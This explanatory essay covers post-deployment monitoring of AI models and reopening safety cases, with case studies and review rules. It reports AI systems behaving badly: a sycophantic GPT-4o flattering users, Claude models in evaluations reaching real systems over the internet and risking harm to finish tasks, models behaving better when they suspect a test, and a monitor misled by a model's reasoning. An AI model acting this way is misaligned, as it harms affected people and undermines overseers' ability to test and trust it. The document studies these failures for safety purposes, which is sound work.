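In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool for studying conversations without having staff read them. Claude summarises each conversation in a sample, and software groups similar summaries. Claude then describes each group, leaving out personal details, and the tool discards groups with too few people. Anthropic has since used the method for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude.

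In a similar OpenAI study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify messages from consumer accounts. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. This is an input shift on a very large scale, and it would have made a test set built around office tasks much less representative.

The privacy rules also hide rare uses. Suppose a tool samples a million conversations and discards any group with fewer than 50 people. A dangerous new use that accounts for one conversation in 100,000 would appear about ten times in the sample, and the tool would discard it. Usage analysis is better at measuring common uses, so a developer needs safety monitoring to find rare ones like this.

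Both of these studies began with consumer products. When another company builds a service on the model, its contract may prevent the developer from keeping the text that goes in and out, and the company may reach the model through a cloud provider. Even with the text, the developer would not know whether a benefits claimant got the right payment. If people download the model and run it themselves, the developer sees none of that use.

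### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company finished the release on Friday and spent the next two days monitoring early use and feedback, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late that night staff changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

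OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. Its offline evaluations, which use prepared test questions, generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. It had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

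The A/B test was probably less independent of the training than it looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and the A/B test counted such ratings too. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training on ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the test then records the change as an improvement. A developer can reduce this problem by judging an update partly on behaviour it did not train for, such as whether the model corrects a user who is plainly wrong.

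OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, to add sycophancy tests, and to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference. Announcements help with detection because users who know an update's date can say whether a problem began before or after it.

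The failure came from a change to the model, but an assumption about users was also out of date. OpenAI wrote that it was seeing more use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone formatting a spreadsheet. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, gives the number of weekly users as 500 million, so even an uncommon use involved many people.

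### Worse answers from an unchanged model

In August 2025, people began complaining that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the model.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **5 August** | A routing fault starts sending about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server |
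| **Early August** | First complaints arrive, and Anthropic cannot easily tell them from the normal variation in feedback |
| **25 August** | Two more faults begin. One sometimes puts Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other affects how the system picks the next word |
| **29 August** | A routine change to how servers share work makes the routing fault much worse. Complaints jump, but staff don't immediately connect the two |
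| **31 August** | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| **2–4 September** | Anthropic begins fixing the faults |
| **17 September** | Anthropic closes the incident and publishes its explanation |

Anthropic did not start investigating until late August, when complaints about Claude became more frequent and persistent. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that running the service on three hardware platforms is difficult.

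The evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test of the final answer may still record a success. The evaluations were also too noisy. Suppose 10% of answers are normally wrong, and a request sent to the wrong server is twice as likely to get a wrong answer. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 10.08%. Even a test on the live system would need about 2.2 million answers from each period, before and after the change, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 16% of requests are affected, about 6,000 from each period would be enough.

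Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. Some people therefore got one poor answer after another while most noticed nothing, and the average understated how bad the service was for those affected. A developer could look for this by tracking both the overall error rate and the number of users who have several failures in a row.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation. Anthropic's engineers generally could not read a conversation unless the user had submitted it as feedback, and they had no good way to match complaints on social media to recent changes. The company said it would develop more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on the live system, and build better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. It also asked people to keep sending reports from inside the product, which attaches the conversation.

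Complaints were still the first useful signal the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a month of investigating why Claude seemed worse to some users. The company found three changes to its coding product and related tools: a different default for how much the model reasoned, a shortcut for storing data that dropped earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be less wordy. It fixed the last of these on 20 April. None of the changes affected the API, which other software uses to connect directly to the model, so testing through the API would not have revealed the problem.

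In both years the problem came from a change in the system rather than in the world, which made it easier to solve. Anthropic could search its records for a change on the right date and undo it, but a developer can't undo a benefits reform. Dilution is a problem in both cases. If a reform affects 0.8% of questions, the overall error rate may hardly move while the people affected get wrong answers every time. Reports would probably arrive more slowly after a reform, because anyone can see that Thai characters don't belong in an English letter, whereas a claimant may not know that the model has quoted last year's payment rate.

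### The test environment that was connected to the internet

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. The model has to find a hidden piece of information on another computer in what is meant to be a sealed simulation. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but in some exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, it did. Several Claude models reached the internet and got into real organisations' systems.

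Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies a misunderstanding between the two companies as the cause. Neither knew about the open connection. The dates below come from that account and from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **January** | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gets into real systems. Nobody notices |
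| **April** | The earliest of three further incidents takes place |
| **21 July** | OpenAI discloses that its own models broke out of a test environment |
| **23 July** | Anthropic starts reviewing 141,006 test runs and stops all its cybersecurity evaluations |
| **24 July** | It identifies three incidents |
| **27 July** | It notifies Irregular and the affected organisations. The two it manages to reach had not detected anything |
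| **30 July** | It publishes its first account |
| **August** | It finds the January incident while gathering records for METR |
| **9 September** | It reports that a search of 481 million records found no other case as serious |

Finding the first three incidents took a day, but nobody looked for about three months. Another company's misfortune prompted the search, rather than Anthropic's own monitoring. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

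Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's recent work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally only reviewed a sample of records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find incidents this rare. The first three involved six runs out of 141,006. A random 5% sample would have had about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of including at least one of those runs, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the incident.

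The July review had a similar weakness, because it covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. An AI agent had searched for those runs and missed some, including the one from January. The later search covered about 3,400 times as many records. Software first flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. This design was better because it looked for evidence of a connection instead of relying on a list of runs where one was thought possible.

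Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Further experiments suggested that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. None had included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

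The same false belief could also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested an existing monitor, an AI model that reads records after the event, on the Claude Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude's actions, because Claude's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. Newer monitors that watch the test environment live and can block actions caught the behaviour reliably.

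An assumption register could have covered this with one entry: the test machines cannot reach the internet. The signal would be a successful connection to a harmless outside address, attempted before each exercise, and the response would be to cancel the exercise. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, monitor each run live and stop any that goes out of bounds. The model should be told not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access. If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but a false claim about access gives the model a reason to misread what it finds.

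UK AISI had a separate incident in its own tests that summer, although it had deliberately given the models internet access. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, then tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. AISI resumed most of its work around the end of September.

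### When a model suspects a test

In those incidents, models treated the real world as a test. Developers also have to worry about models that correctly recognise a test and behave better because of it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

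This can make revalidation misleading. Suppose both versions of a model misbehave in 10% of tempting situations when they think the situation is real and in 2% when they suspect a test. If the old version suspects a test in 20% of evaluation runs, it will misbehave in 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4% of them. If the new version suspects a test in 80% of runs, the figure falls to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. The developer would see the rate of misbehaviour fall by more than half, although the model's behaviour in real use had not changed.

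The size of the effect in practice is harder to establish. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment with an exercise that tempts models to cheat. When a sentence was added saying that the exercise was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single exercise, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a difference like this between the two versions would make a comparison between them unreliable.

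Anthropic has looked for the effect inside its models. In 43% of audits of Mythos 5.2, researchers' tools connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, according to Anthropic figures quoted in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. This measure is stricter than the 96%, which counts any run in which the model considered that it might be being tested. But cheema objects that neither figure shows how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

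Other results are less worrying. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected an evaluation and 39% of the others. But suspicion did not seem to affect results systematically, and in one run a model guessed that it was in a simulated test and still took the unsafe action. The 15-point gap may also partly reflect the tasks, since obviously dangerous requests may look more like tests and be easier to refuse.

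Developers can also make tests more convincing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that simulate work as a research assistant inside an AI company. The four models studied could not reliably tell records of these simulations from records of real use. Those models are older than the ones causing concern now, so a developer would need to repeat the check with each new model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for this, which measures both how well a model recognises tests and how recognisable each test is.

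Counting how often a model mentions being tested does not show how often it suspects a test. Forkast reports that the safety lab Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less suspicious, or may just have written its suspicions down less often. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor a model were weakening, some faster than they expected.

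A developer can still learn from repeated tests if it gives bad results more weight than good ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that its surroundings are simulated. In the paper's experiments, Mythos 5 often attacked people in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because the model may have behaved well only for the test.

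The developer can estimate how much weaker by running part of each evaluation twice, once with a sentence announcing the test and once without. If the results differ widely, the model's behaviour depends on whether it has identified the situation as a test, and its scores should count for less. If the results are the same, the model may be consistent, or it may have identified the test both times, so the developer also needs a comparison with real use. In the example above, checking 400 comparable situations from live conversations would give about 10%, plus or minus three percentage points, which is clearly different from the evaluation's 3.6%.

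Outside testers can rarely make that comparison because they don't have the conversations, and sometimes they don't have the model either. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had tested Mythos 5.

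## Reopening the safety case for a frontier model

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer has to decide that its risks are acceptable. A failed test or a run of user reports may later undermine one of the reasons for that decision. The developer must then work out which reason is affected and whether the model can stay in use. A safety case makes this easier because it sets out the argument for the model's safety claim by claim.

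### How one failed assumption undoes the conclusion

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model will not significantly increase the risk of a major cyberattack. A very simplified safety case might look like this:

- **Conclusion:** releasing the model does not significantly increase the risk of a major cyberattack
  - **Capability:** the model cannot find unknown flaws in well-defended systems
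    - *Assumption:* the developer tested it with tools as good as those attackers have
  - **Safeguards:** filters block requests for help with known methods of attack
    - *Assumption:* the filters are running everywhere, and attackers have no reliable way round them
  - **Use:** people can reach the model only through the filters
    - *Assumption:* nobody has stolen the model's weights, and customers with an exemption are trustworthy

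The conclusion needs all three claims. If somebody publishes a scaffold that lets the model find unknown flaws, the capability claim becomes false. The other two claims can stay true, because the developer tested its filters only against known methods, but the conclusion no longer follows. The model may still be safe, since the filters might stop the new attacks too, but the developer hasn't shown that they do.

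Small risks to each claim add up over a model's life. If each of the three claims has a 2% chance of failing in any month, independently of the others, the chance that all three still hold is 70% after six months (0.98¹⁸), 48% after a year and 11% after three years.

A developer can add a backup, for example by testing the filters against attacks the model cannot yet carry out. New attacks would then become a danger only if the claims about the model's capability and its safeguards both failed. At the same rates, the chance of that within a year is under 5%. The backup helps much less if the two claims share an assumption. A model that recognises tests might hide its abilities and behave well during them, which would undermine the evidence about both its abilities and its intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists hidden capabilities and undetected awareness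 of tests among its limitations.

Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, and revised its rating for chemical and biological weapons because of it. Anthropic had published its previous risk report in February, so one scheduled review had already missed the gap. A review can easily miss such a gap if it repeats the previous description of a safeguard without testing the safeguard again.

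### Safety cases that change during use

Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, propose a system for keeping a safety case up to date. The developer writes it in a form that software can check and ties its claims to safety performance indicators, as developers of self-driving cars do. When new evidence crosses a threshold, the software marks the claims that depend on it, and people decide how to revise the argument.

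For the cyberattack example, the indicators might look like this. The values are illustrative.

| Claim | Indicator | Reopen the case if |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Monthly test on hard hacking tasks, using the best public scaffold | The model solves any task set aside as a warning |
| **Safeguards** | 1,000 harmless imitations of dangerous requests a month, sent through every live product | The filters block fewer than 980 |
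| **Use** | List of customers exempt from the filters; security alerts about the weights | An exemption has no approved reason, or theft is suspected |

If the filters normally block 99% of such requests, the second threshold will almost never give a false alarm, and if the rate falls to 97%, it will catch the drop more than 95% of the time. A check like this might have found Anthropic's gap in its first month, provided the requests went through the affected part of the service.

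Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template for a cyberattack safety case, rather than one a developer was relying on for a live model. They also left open whether the original argument is correct, so the system could efficiently update an argument that remains flawed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update a case after deployment as a topic for further research.

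The closest existing practice to reopening a safety case is probably Anthropic's series of risk reports, which are revised every few months. In an early report, Anthropic tried to specify in advance how long its conclusion would hold. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic meant its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to also apply to future models that stayed within a specified scope.

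A more basic obstacle to automation is that software can only mark a claim as false if somebody has written it precisely enough to be false. It is much easier to be that precise about "the filters block 98% of these requests" than about "the model does not have dangerous goals". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

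### What obliges a developer to look again

The most detailed rules are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing it is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume a developer who follows the Code is complying with the AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models must send the EU's AI Office a risk report before putting a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The report has to justify why the risks are acceptable and, much like a short assumption register, describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

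The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include new tools, more computing power for each answer, changed uses, serious incidents and better testing methods. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish updating the report before the change reaches the market.

The Code also requires an update every six months, but only for a developer's most capable models. Even then, the developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and access have not changed. This exemption weakens the six-month rule as a check on changes outside the model. If attackers find a new way round the filters, the model is still the same, so the rule alone does not require the developer to look again. The developer has to notice the problem through the monitoring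 that the Code requires after release.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, describes a commitment to track, document and report incidents throughout a model's life. These reports have their own deadlines, which BCLP gives as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Brookings, a research institute, adds that developers must publish a transparency report, including the results of risk assessments, before they release or modify a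 frontier model. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, they must also send the state's emergency office rolling summaries of their internal assessments. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and puts penalties at up to $1 million per violation. Unless such an incident occurs, the law does not require developers to reassess an unmodified model when the world around it changes.

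Developers have also made their own promises. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. It must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

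The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers new frontier models, as well as changes in how an existing model is deployed that make the earlier safety reports inapplicable. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses early-warning tests to detect when a model may be approaching a dangerous level of capability. The company then prepares a safety case, which it may revise after release as its understanding of the threats improves.

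| | Trigger | Deadline | Reviewer | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Code** | Justification materially undermined; six months for the most capable models, if changed | Before a deliberate change reaches the market; otherwise a reasonable time | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; AI Office receives the report | Summary, where it helps to assess or reduce risk |
| **SB 53** | New or substantially modified model; yearly review of the framework | By release; 30 days for a changed framework | Developer | Transparency report and framework, with redactions |
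| **Anthropic** | Calendar; significantly more capable public model; riskier internal model | Every 3–6 months; 30 days for an internal model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; outsiders in some cases | Risk report, with redactions |
| **OpenAI** | New frontier model; significant change in deployment | Before deployment | Internal safety group advises and leaders decide | Results published with major releases |
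| **Google DeepMind** | Early-warning test reaches its alert threshold | Before general release | Company governance body | Governments told of serious unmitigated risks |

Most of these triggers apply only when the developer releases or changes something. Only the EU Code lists changes in use and in testing methods as reasons to reopen the safety argument for a model already on the market. Anthropic is the only developer that commits to a regular public report that includes unchanged models.

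The promises also differ in legal force. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law, so it matters which document that is. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both that framework and the company's looser scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. A developer needs some freedom to replace a bad test, but outsiders can rely on a deadline only if the developer can't change it when it becomes inconvenient.

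### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July 2026. It rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings (harm from models that act on goals their developer did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to its recent cybersecurity incidents.

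Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

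The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models again for this review, so their agreement is a judgement about Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

Anthropic's report makes eight main claims, and only the first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, is about capability. The others include claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the company would probably prevent much of the harm from misalignment it knows about. If the first claim failed, Anthropic could still rely on the others, but METR's reviewers would lose their main reason for agreeing.

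### Why a conclusion based on limited capability expires

Even if a developer is right that a model is too weak to do serious harm, the same argument may soon fail for its successor. Suppose serious sabotage would take a model 16 hours of unsupervised work, today's best model can manage two hours, and the time models can manage doubles every five months. The argument would then last about 15 months, or three doublings. But if tests can show only that today's model manages between two and eight hours, the argument might last just five months.

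Tests are becoming too easy to measure the upper limit of frontier models' capabilities. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and partly because of information from Anthropic. That is reasonable evidence, but it would give little warning if a model jumped above the trend.

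The same difficulty affects claims that AI is not yet dangerously speeding up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic thought they had not, though SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying it was less confident in that assessment.

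METR had much better access for this second review. However, in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about the risk, but readers have to trust its judgement on the points that matter most, and will have trouble telling later whether the evidence has gone out of date.

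Anthropic accepts in its policy that arguments from limited capability are temporary. It says the first safety case for misalignment can rely heavily on such limits while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it recommends that developers add evidence from restrictions on what models can do, monitoring, and tests of whether models tend to deceive or sabotage. This order is sensible, provided developers build the later evidence before they need it. Jurkovic and colleagues' doubts about monitoring suggest that this work was not as far along in July as it should have been.

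Reviews also take time. One review came out 97 days after the date the report covered, and another, on automated research, came out 113 days after. Both could be correct about the July models and still be of little use for judging the models Anthropic was using when the reviews appeared. Under its policy, Anthropic asks formal outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. The policy requires such a review only if the report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, or if the trust that oversees the company requests one.

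### Fixed dates or events?

Events can trigger a review sooner than a fixed date can if somebody notices them, but scheduled reviews catch some of what people miss. Suppose a developer learns of 70% of important changes within two weeks and of the rest only at a scheduled review. If reviews happen every six months, the missed changes wait three months on average, so the average delay for all changes is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3, or about 1.25 months. The average would be three months with scheduled reviews alone, and the developer might never learn of 30% of the changes with event triggers alone.

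A yearly review like PATTERN's would be too slow for most hosted frontier models, which may be close to retirement by their second review. But very short intervals can make tests worse. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, having used the time to improve them, and then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). A developer could also keep the three-month deadline for a small set of quick checks and allow six months for the full review.

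At each scheduled review, reviewers should have to retest at least one assumption under each major claim, even if no alarm has sounded. They should also set a date after which the approval lapses unless somebody renews it. Otherwise, if the next review is late, the old conclusion stays in force because nobody has replaced it.

### Who reviews the old models?

The more often a developer releases models, the more older ones it has to look after. If it releases four a year and keeps each available for 18 months, it has six in use at any time. Fully reviewing each one at launch and every six months afterwards would mean 12 reviews a year, compared with four if it reviewed models only at launch. The other eight would require staff the developer also needs for the next release.

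Developers therefore have good reason to review older models as a group. Anthropic's August report includes them, but its section on models other than the two most capable takes up about one page of a misalignment chapter that is more than 65 pages long. This brief treatment is partly justified, because if the strongest model is too weak to carry out some kind of sabotage, a weaker one probably is too.

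A short review of an old model should concentrate on its safeguards and uses, which may differ from its successor's. An older model may have older filters, attackers have had longer to study it, and customers may have connected it to tools that didn't exist when it was released. It may also be used in more important places than its successor, because hospitals and government agencies are slow to switch. The developer could try the newest attacks on it, test it with the best current scaffold, check that the filters still run, and ask its largest customers what they now use the model for.

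Someone has to be responsible for that work after the original team has moved on. The developer could name one person for each supported version, with the authority to restrict or retire it, and keep the role filled until the last customer stops using it. If the developer can't spare anyone to review a model, it should retire the model sooner, with enough notice for customers to test a replacement.

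Even a careful developer cannot do the whole review. It may know that a new attack works on an old model, but not that a benefits agency uses that model to summarise claimants' letters. The agency needs its own, much smaller safety case, which should list the developer's findings it depends on and name the person who will review the case when those findings change. If a model's weights have been published, the developer cannot withdraw it, so the deployer's review may be the only one with any effect.
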